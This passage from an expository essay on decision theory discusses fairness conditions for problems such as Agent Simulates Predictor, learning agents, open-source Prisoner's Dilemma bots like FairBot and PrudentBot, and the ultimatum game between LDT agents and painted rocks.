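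In the second version, the agent and the predictor swap resources. The agent now has PA and unlimited time, so it can follow the predictor's program to the end. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes gets it $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is that taking both gets it $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor quickly proves this in ZFC and leaves the box empty.

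So the agent wins when it has less time and stronger axioms, because it then knows how the contents depend on its choice without first finding out what they are. A comment on the post suggests that the losing agent may be right to take both boxes, since PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter is still worried that this agent can prove one-boxing would get it nothing.

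### Four answers about fairness

In 2018 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair problem. He accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's decision. But he argued that a weak predictor can foresee the decision only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the predictor's response also depends on the algorithm. The table above supports his argument for a single round.

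Slepnev agreed that the game doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory, all basically equivalent, and the game doesn't fit any of them.

- **Single-player extensive-form games.** These are trees of choices and chance events, in which the player must follow the same rule at any points it can't tell apart. Newcomb's problem has one such point for the predictor's simulation and another for the real choice.
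- **Programs with a halting oracle.** The oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever finish.
- **Formulas of provability logic.** Fallenstein's modal games are of this kind.

None of these classes can represent a difference in computing power. A tree shows what the player chooses but not how long the choice takes to compute. A halting oracle answers questions that no ordinary computer could, and provability logic covers whether a proof exists, regardless of its length. Slepnev had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs and called this an open question. It matters because any agent someone could build would be an ordinary program.

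Even the trees don't fully specify what the player can do. In a comment on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Scott Garrabrant considers the game in which Omega puts money in the box that it predicts the player won't take. A deterministic program with no outside source of randomness can't win, but the trees may let the player toss a coin.

Gordon Seidoh Worley thought the unfair problems were those with physically impossible predictors, such as an Omega that never makes a mistake. He was less bothered by predictors with very specific demands, because real people, especially toddlers, make such demands. By his standard, Agent Simulates Predictor is fairer than Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

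Wei Dai counted a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He thought that this game was a simplified form of a bargaining problem described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The agent would be better off if it couldn't predict the human. (Soares and Fallenstein credit this problem to Slepnev, but Dai believed that he had come up with it himself.)

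Dai also questioned whether anyone needs a class of fair problems. If a theory could handle Agent Simulates Predictor without doing worse elsewhere, he saw no reason to define a class that excludes that game. Leong suspected that doing well in it would mean doing badly in others. Dai replied that a combined procedure could identify the type of problem and then apply whichever of two theories handles it better. This could work only if the weak predictor can follow the identification step, and someone could still design an evil problem for the combined procedure.

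Dai thought it better to look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems we or our AIs will actually face. This would mean giving up the optimality claim, which covers even rare games. Leong answered that fair classes had already been useful for developing theories, since one had led to causal decision theory and another to timeless decision theory.

### Why repetition might make the game fair

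Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of logical inductors, gave the fourth answer to Leong. She thought the game looks fair if one imagines a long series of rounds. Her argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Both sides have more computing time in each round than in the one before. They can therefore simulate all the earlier rounds and know what happened in them.
2. The predictor is a logical inductor, which assigns probability pₜ to the agent's taking action 1 in round t.
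3. Suppose the agent always takes action 1. A logical inductor can't go on underestimating such a regular pattern, so pₜ approaches 1.
4. The same holds for any other pattern that a trader in the inductor's market can calculate quickly enough, such as taking action 1 in every even round. The source code that produces the pattern doesn't matter in the long run.
5. Agents with the same pattern of behaviour therefore earn the same average payoff in the long run. An agent that always takes action 1 gets $1,000,000 a round, and one that always takes action 2 gets $1,000.

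The average payoff is then determined by the agent's policy, for agents whose behaviour the predictor can learn. The argument still doesn't cover an agent that bases its choices on digits of pi that the predictor can't calculate.

The earlier rounds don't have to physically happen. Taylor refers to the idea that all games are repeated games in "logical time", meaning that agents can learn from similar games by reasoning about them. According to *Logical Time*, agents that use logical inductors can predict each other well by looking at what similar agents do in similar situations. An agent in a one-round game might work through smaller versions of the game before it acts.

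### What the argument assumes about the two learners

Taylor's argument shows that always taking action 1 would pay well, but not that a learning agent will adopt this policy. An evidential agent that uses a logical inductor, and occasionally acts at random to learn about both actions, provably settles on action 2 in all its other rounds. Because the agent has more computing power than the predictor, its inductor learns what pₜ is, and its expected payoffs for the two actions then differ only by the extra $1,000.

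Asymptotic decision theory does better because its agent considers how much a whole strategy would earn. As *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* explains, this makes always taking both boxes look bad, because the predictor wouldn't pay an agent that did so. More realistic reasoning about the current round would favour taking both boxes and earn less in the end.

One major obstacle Garrabrant identified for a decision theory based on logical inductors is that the agent can't be updateless about computations. In this game, an updateless agent would choose as if it had not yet worked out p.

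The result by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues about ratifiable policies points to a similar limit. If an agent always takes action 1 and the predictor responds to this habit, p is 1 and action 2 would pay $1,001,000, so always taking action 1 isn't ratifiable. An agent that only learns the value of each action in the current round can't settle on it. To do so, it would have to consider how its behaviour now will affect later predictions.

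In a discussion with Abram Demski in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Kosoy argued that a learning agent will learn to one-box if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Such a predictor is weak enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, she expected the agent to settle on two-boxing.

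Demski objected that even with a predictor that learns, an agent might not care enough about later rounds. A simple case shows how much patience it needs. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last action, and the agent values a dollar in the next round at β dollars now. Taking action 2 instead of action 1 gains it $1,000 now and loses it $1,000,000 in the next round. This is worthwhile if:

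1,000 > β × 1,000,000, so β < 0.001

A problem also arises if the predictor knows which round is last. It will predict action 2 in that round whatever the agent has done before. The agent then has no reason to take action 1 in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn, back to the first.

Kosoy thought that an impatient agent is right to take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. Demski disagreed, arguing that if both sides could think for a while before the first round, the predictor might foresee the agent's choice in that round, so an agent that would predictably take one box would earn more immediately. Kosoy doubted that one could assume both a much stronger agent and a predictor that gets the first round right, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could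 do this but had no reason to.

Demski's remedy is for the agent to decide early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and to use the rest of its time for other calculations. It could learn to do this by practising on smaller games. But if the agent decides too early, it will choose badly in games that need more thought. Demski admitted that choosing how long to think is an awkward trade-off, and said he would like a standard of rationality that clarified it.

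Kosoy was never convinced that the one-round version with a logical predictor is fair. She once joked that the weakest predictor is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will. In our version, this predictor would always print p = 0. Action 1 then pays nothing and action 2 pays $1,000, so any sensible agent takes action 2. Demski accepted that some predictors are so weak that the agent should ignore them.

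An agent that first works out p and then takes action 2 may be playing badly or being persecuted, in the senses distinguished earlier. It plays badly if the predictor would have raised p for an agent whose procedure chose action 1 early. If the predictor always prints 0, the agent is persecuted and has done as well as it could. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the weak predictor would have responded to a different procedure.

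### Testing promises instead of measuring regret

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer set a standard for learning agents that doesn't depend on the rewards that untaken actions would have brought. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, an agent faces a series of choices. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and learns the reward for that option only. The agent has a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a certain time. In each round, each hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward.

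The standard has two requirements. First, the agent must not keep overestimating its rewards. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward it receives, the following average must shrink to zero or below in the long run:

(1/T) × Σₜ₌₁ᵀ (eₜ − rₜ)

Second, the agent needs a reason to reject hypotheses that promise more than its own estimate. It has to test them by taking the options they recommend. If M is the set of rounds in which it tests a hypothesis and hₜ is what the hypothesis promises, the hypothesis has this record up to round T:

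Σ (rₜ − hₜ), over the rounds t in M up to T

If the agent never stops rejecting the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it. In other words, the agent may ignore large promises only if it keeps finding them false.

An auction among the hypotheses produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let each of them eventually bid again.

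A more familiar standard is low regret, which requires that the agent's average reward not fall below what the alternatives would have earned. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer reject it for two reasons, one of which is that some games make it impossible. In the game they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that chooses A gets 0.5 when B would have paid 1, and an agent that chooses B gets nothing when A would have paid 0.5, so its regret is 0.5 in every round either way. Tossing an unpredictable coin would make low regret possible, but they don't want rationality to depend on having such a coin. Under their own standard, the agent learns to take A almost every time, because the hypothesis "take A and get 0.5" is always correct.

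Their other reason is that minimising regret can also minimise reward. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes the first option with probability q, and the two options pay:

First option: 1/4 + q/2

Second option: 1/4 + 3q/4

The agent's expected reward rises from 0.25 when q is 0 to 0.75 when q is 1, but its regret, q²/4, also rises, from 0 to 0.25. An agent that minimises regret therefore always takes the second option, and its expected reward is a third of what it could have been.

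Agents that meet the new standard learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing promises an accurate reward. This result doesn't automatically carry over to Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's usual behaviour but can't foresee its tests. If the agent usually takes action 1, a test of action 2 pays about $1,001,000. A hypothesis that promises this amount is then accurate, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and starts to take action 2 more often. Once the agent usually takes action 2, a test of action 1 pays almost nothing. The agent can therefore settle on action 2, earning about $1,000 a round, and still meet the standard.

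This calculation goes beyond the paper, but one of the paper's theorems suggests that a weak predictor would miss some tests. If a hypothesis could always calculate the agent's choice, it could promise the highest reward and always recommend a different option. The agent would then never test the hypothesis, and so could never justify rejecting it. An agent that meets the standard must therefore be harder to compute than the hypotheses it considers, except where it already expects the highest reward or has only one option.

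The standard applies to any series of choices, so it doesn't require a class of fair games. But it doesn't support the optimality claim, because it doesn't compare the agent's earnings with those of other agents. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the one-line program may earn a thousand times as much as an agent that meets the standard.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies learning agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Such an agent assigns probabilities to different "universes", each describing the agent and its environment together. It can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays against an exact copy in a game where each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do.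 The agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

The main results require a "grain of truth", which means that the agent must consider the real universe possible. If it does, its predictions become accurate in the long run, even if the other agents are learning and changing. A group of such agents also comes close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

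This requirement is hard to meet when the environment contains other agents of the same type, because each agent's list of universes must include universes containing agents with similar lists. The first part of the paper assumes that the requirement holds. Meulemans and colleagues then construct agents that meet it by giving them access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. These agents can consider all computable universes, but they could not run on an ordinary computer.

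Defining fairness as having a grain of truth would be the counterpart, for agents that learn, of Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that agents have accurate beliefs. But whether a game meets this definition depends on which universes the agent considers. If an agent considers only universes in which the money is on the left, a plain choice with $10 on the right would be unfair to it, and a simple agent would have an excuse for losing an ordinary game.

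The condition also allows games that target an agent. In the shiny-box game aimed at a procedure that settles for the shiny box, the agent can correctly predict both its own choice and the $10 it will get, while a rival collects $1,000. In Agent Simulates Predictor, accurate beliefs contribute to the agent's low payoff. If an agent has learned exactly what the weak predictor will do and cares only about the current round, action 2 looks $1,000 better even by evidential reasoning, so the agent takes it and gets about $1,000, although all its beliefs are true.

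## Games in which the other players may be unfair

The weak predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor responds to how easily it can follow the agent's reasoning. Other players that can read an agent's source code may respond to much more, treating the agent differently because of its programming language or a stray comment, even when the rule that turns actions into payoffs is the same for everyone.

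### A neutral table and a prejudiced opponent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Let the payoffs be as follows.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | $2 | $0 |
| You defect | $3 | $1 |

Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the open-source version, the players are programs, and each can read the other's code before acting.

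*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of IsMeBot get $2 each. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs no longer match, so both defect and get $1 each.

The table treats all players alike, so it is action-determined. But from one player's point of view, the opponent is part of the game. IsMeBot and a program that always cooperates both cooperate against IsMeBot, but the first gets $2 and the second gets nothing.

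One could treat the opponent as part of the game and require the combined game to be action-determined. This would exclude games against IsMeBot, but also games against much more reasonable opponents.

### An opponent that asks how you treat others

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that decide by searching for proofs. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Assuming PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it.

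Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which PA proves a statement S whenever it proves "if PA proves S, then S is true". Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA proves S, each FairBot has the proof it needs and cooperates, so S is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The two programs don't have to share any code or even be written in the same programming language.

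*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* offers a more intuitive version, in which a "fair" player is one that plays like FairBot. A player betrays you if it defects even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player defects if and only if it can't rule out being betrayed. If it has a proof that you cooperate, it has ruled out betrayal and cooperates, so it never betrays anyone. Another fair player knows this and cooperates too. Showing that the two descriptions of FairBot are equivalent still takes Löb's theorem.

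FairBot gets only $2 against CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, when it could get $3 by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if both PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

| PrudentBot's opponent | Opponent's action against DefectBot | PrudentBot gets | Opponent gets |
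| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| DefectBot | Defects | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | Defects | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | Defects | $2 | $2 |

Barasz and colleagues conclude that an agent that acts on proofs about its opponent can exploit CooperateBot while cooperating with FairBot only if it considers how the opponent treats a third agent, such as DefectBot. Suppose that an agent considers only proofs about how the opponent treats it, and that PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both.

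A game against PrudentBot is not action-determined, because FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but FairBot gets $2 and CooperateBot gets nothing. The game also fails Yudkowsky and Soares's looser standard, because your payoff depends on how you would behave in a different dilemma. Still, PrudentBot seems a fair opponent. Its move depends only on what you would do, not on your code or your name, and there is a sensible reason for it to check.

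### Fair agents and fair problems

A contributor to LessWrong, having found no definition in the literature that admits PrudentBot but excludes prejudiced opponents, proposed a series of four.

1. A fair environment is a function, possibly random, from the actions of all the players to their payoffs: F(x₁, …, x_N) = (X₁, …, X_N). This is the action-determined condition for several players.
2. An agent takes a fair environment and a list of the agents in it, including itself, and returns a probability for each of its own actions.
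3. A fair agent is one whose choice depends only on the probabilities it assigns to what a finite collection of agents would do in fair environments. Any agent in the collection that isn't a player in the original game must itself be fair.
4. A fair problem is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other players are fair agents.

PrudentBot qualifies if we count proofs as certainty. Its choice depends on what you would do in two Prisoner's Dilemmas with the neutral table above, one against PrudentBot and one against DefectBot. DefectBot isn't in the original game, but it is fair because its choice doesn't depend on anything.

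Newcomb's problem is also fair by this standard. The predictor is a second player who fills the box or leaves it empty, depending on how likely she thinks you are to take one box. She may also make a mistake 1% of the time, since an agent's choice can be random. An Omega that pays you for consciously endorsing one-boxing is not a fair agent, because a state of mind isn't an action in any environment.

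BlueEyedBot plays like FairBot against players with blue eyes and defects against everyone else. Two FairBots that differ only in eye colour would behave identically in every fair problem, but BlueEyedBot treats them differently, so BlueEyedBot isn't fair. MetaBlueEyedBot's unfairness is harder to detect because it never checks eye colour. It plays like FairBot against players that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot and defects against the rest.

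| Player | Gets from BlueEyedBot | Gets from MetaBlueEyedBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot with blue eyes | $2 | $2 |
| FairBot with green eyes | $1 | $1 |
| CooperateBot with green eyes | $0 | $2 |

A player with green eyes can get MetaBlueEyedBot to cooperate only by being willing to let BlueEyedBot exploit it. The last clause of the third definition is meant to exclude opponents like MetaBlueEyedBot, which is unfair because its choice depends on what the player would do against BlueEyedBot, an unfair agent that isn't a player in the original game.

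The definition is agent-neutral because it places no condition on the designated player. An agent's simplicity therefore does not make a game unfair. For example, the left-taker's plain choice involves no other player, so it is fair however badly the left-taker does.

### Circular definitions and hidden prejudice

The contributor admits several faults, including that the definition of a fair agent refers to fair agents. Suppose P cooperates with players that cooperate with Q, and Q cooperates with players that cooperate with P. Then P is fair if and only if Q is fair, so we can consistently call both of them fair or neither.

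As a remedy, the contributor proposes ranking agents by complexity, for example by the largest number of environments an agent can consider in one decision, and letting each agent refer only to outside agents of lower rank. PrudentBot considers two environments and DefectBot none, so PrudentBot passes. P and Q fail because neither can rank below the other, although neither seems prejudiced. The contributor worries that the ranking would exclude other interesting agents and is unsure whether the definition blocks every variation on MetaBlueEyedBot.

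A second difficulty is that a game may not have a definite outcome when the agents predict each other. The contributor allows random choices in the hope that exactly one outcome will always be consistent, but concedes that this may require further restrictions. These do seem necessary, because if two drivers each choose the side of the road that they expect the other to choose, they could consistently both keep left or both keep right.

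The third fault is probably the most serious. The definition restricts how an agent uses its probabilities but not where they come from, so an agent can have BlueEyedBot's prejudice built into its estimates. For example, an agent might cooperate if it thinks you are at least 90% likely to cooperate, but assign a 99% probability of cooperation to players with blue eyes and 1% to everyone else. Formally, its choice depends only on what it expects you to do.

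Requiring accurate estimates would not alone fix this, because each estimate helps bring about the behaviour it predicts. If the agent faces a FairBot with green eyes, it expects defection and defects. FairBot then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the low estimate was right. If FairBot has blue eyes and can prove how the agent will treat it, both cooperate, and the high estimate was also right.

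### Why tournaments of modal agents avoid the problem

FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents in the sense of provability logic. In a tournament of such agents, an agent X decides by a formula of this kind:

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ)

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and φ may use the statements about Z only inside boxes, as claims about what PA proves. The formula cannot refer to features of Z other than its behaviour, such as eye colour. If PA proves that two opponents behave identically towards every agent, replacing the statements about one with those about the other does not change the formula's value, so X must treat them alike.

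A program like IsMeBot can't be a modal agent, because it treats itself differently from a copy with a changed comment. BlueEyedBot can't be one either. This also excludes MetaBlueEyedBot, which refers to BlueEyedBot, since a modal agent may refer only to other modal agents. Those agents must be simpler than the one referring to them, which prevents circular references like the one between P and Q. All modal agents rely on the same kind of proof, so none can use private estimates.

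The protection covers only agents that PA can prove equivalent. FairBot defects against a program designed to cooperate if PA is consistent, just as the host who demanded a proof refused to pay such an agent. The program therefore gets nothing from playing FairBot, while CooperateBot gets $2. FairBot still counts as a fair agent, so the definition allows opponents to penalise players for being hard to predict.

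Even a tournament in which every player is fair may have no best player. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot is fair by the definition above, since it considers only your behaviour against a fair opponent. CooperateBot gets $2 from it and PrudentBot gets $1.

TrollBot illustrates a general result. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. The agent whose opponent cooperates gets at least $2, and the one whose opponent defects gets at most $1. So for any modal agent, every modal agent that behaves differently can beat it in some fair problem. If F contains all fair problems, no modal agent can satisfy the optimality claim.

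Barasz and colleagues think that one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the agents one would meet. But less perverse opponents also cause trouble. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot can't achieve mutual cooperation with at least one member of a family of slower relatives of FairBot. Against the member with which PrudentBot can't cooperate, CooperateBot gets $2 and PrudentBot gets $1.

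### Should an agent care whether its opponents are fair?

One reply to the proposed definitions is an objection to the whole project of defining fairness. A thought experiment states what situation the agent is in, but a real agent has to infer this from what it observes, and the statement gives it no reason to revise its prior beliefs about which situations are likely. It should prepare for whatever it might observe, giving more weight to the possibilities it cares about more. On this view, fair opponents deserve no special attention. This seems right as advice to an agent, but it doesn't help someone comparing two agents decide which losses count against them, which is the purpose of a fairness condition.

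In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, jaek (2019) doubts that any problem is fair if other agents have access to the player's source code or to copies of the player. This standard would exclude nearly everything discussed here. jaek distinguishes three kinds of predictor. The first simulates the agent, which jaek considers unfair. The second judges the agent by the record of similar agents. Taking one box then makes sense if the agent expects its population to face many such predictors and gains more from the group's extra money than from its own extra dollar. The third judges the agent by its own record, so an agent that expects to meet this kind often should build a reputation for taking one box.

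In a comment on the post, Vaniver expects programs to reason about each other's code fairly soon, if only because human operators will examine programs before running them. No procedure can do well everywhere, so Vaniver sees the label "unfair" as a way of choosing where to do badly. It is worth losing in situations that never arise in order to win in those that do. By that standard, jaek's exclusion is a bad choice if agents that read code become common, while ignoring TrollBot does very little harm.

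### A rock that gets nine dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. Logical decision theories (LDT) include functional and updateless decision theory. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* describes a proposer who uses causal or evidential decision theory and can simulate a responder who uses updateless decision theory. The proposer finds that the responder would reject any offer below $9, and so offers $9.

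*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which this sort of firmness earns more than LDT does. The game is symmetrical, and is the bargaining problem that Dai discussed, except that each player must name at least $1 of the $10. The opponent is an LDT agent that can predict the player. If the player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the opponent names $1, as the updateless agent did against the human, and the rock gets $9. If the player is another LDT agent, the two are in the same position and share at most $10, so each can expect at most $5.

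The opponent accepts $1 of the $10 from a natural rock but not from a reasoner. The player can't get around this by turning itself into a rock or sending one it has made, because the opponent knows that the player had a choice and refuses to reward the trick.

The post extends the argument to every agent X by considering how X plays against the $9 rock.

1. If X always names $1, consider the game in which the opponent is X. By symmetry, X can expect at most $5 against itself, but the $9 rock gets $9.
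2. If X sometimes names more than $1, consider the game in which the opponent is the $9 rock. X gets nothing whenever it names more, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

The post concludes that if rationality means winning, no agent is rational in every problem.

A defender of LDT replies in the comments that the first game is unfair. The opponent gives in to rocks but not to reasoners who name the same sum, so the payoff depends directly on the player's algorithm. The defender cites Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class*, which excludes such games, and compares the first game with a version of Discrimination that pays $100 to everyone except agents that have ever used LDT.

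The post answers that if games against LDT agents are unfair, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents either. Calling LDT the best theory for fair problems would then be like calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise race because it could beat all the tortoises. The post also proposes calling an agent allowable only if games against it are allowable. If the rocks are allowable too, the two-case argument then shows that every allowable agent loses some allowable game.

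The four definitions given earlier lead to the same result. A rock is a fair agent, because its choice doesn't depend on anything. If X is a fair agent too, both games in the argument are fair problems, and X loses one of them to a rock. The argument applies to every agent except those that always give in to a natural $9 rock and are unfair opponents themselves. An LDT agent may be one of these exceptions if it treats natural and manufactured rocks differently, although both name $9 in every game. Its supporters can then call it the best on fair problems only by leaving out games against agents like itself.

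The defender denies that this makes the claim empty. Playing against one's own copy is a reasonable problem, in which LDT agents probably get $5 each while $9 rocks get nothing. But the defender rejects comparing the LDT agent with a natural rock, because nobody designing an agent can choose to make one. A rock that the designer makes and sends would get slightly less than $5, so the LDT agent does no worse than any alternative the designer has. Another commenter adds that a natural rock wants nothing and gains nothing by winning, and that if somebody put the rock there to get the money, that person is the real opponent.

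This is a good defence of building LDT agents, but it changes the claim. The optimality claim compares a procedure with every rival, not just those a designer could send without the opponent finding out.

Commenters also mention a solution by Yudkowsky in which the LDT agent responds at random, so that a greedy demand earns less than a fair one. If the agent accepts a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, the rock expects slightly less than $5 and no longer does better than an LDT player who gets $5. The agent can use the same odds against all rocks, natural or manufactured, so it can't be accused of discriminating between them. But it now falls under the second case, because it expects about $0.56 against the $9 rock, while a $1 rock would get $1. The agent gives up the other $0.44 to discourage people from sending it rocks, and in a single game against a natural rock it gets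 nothing in return.
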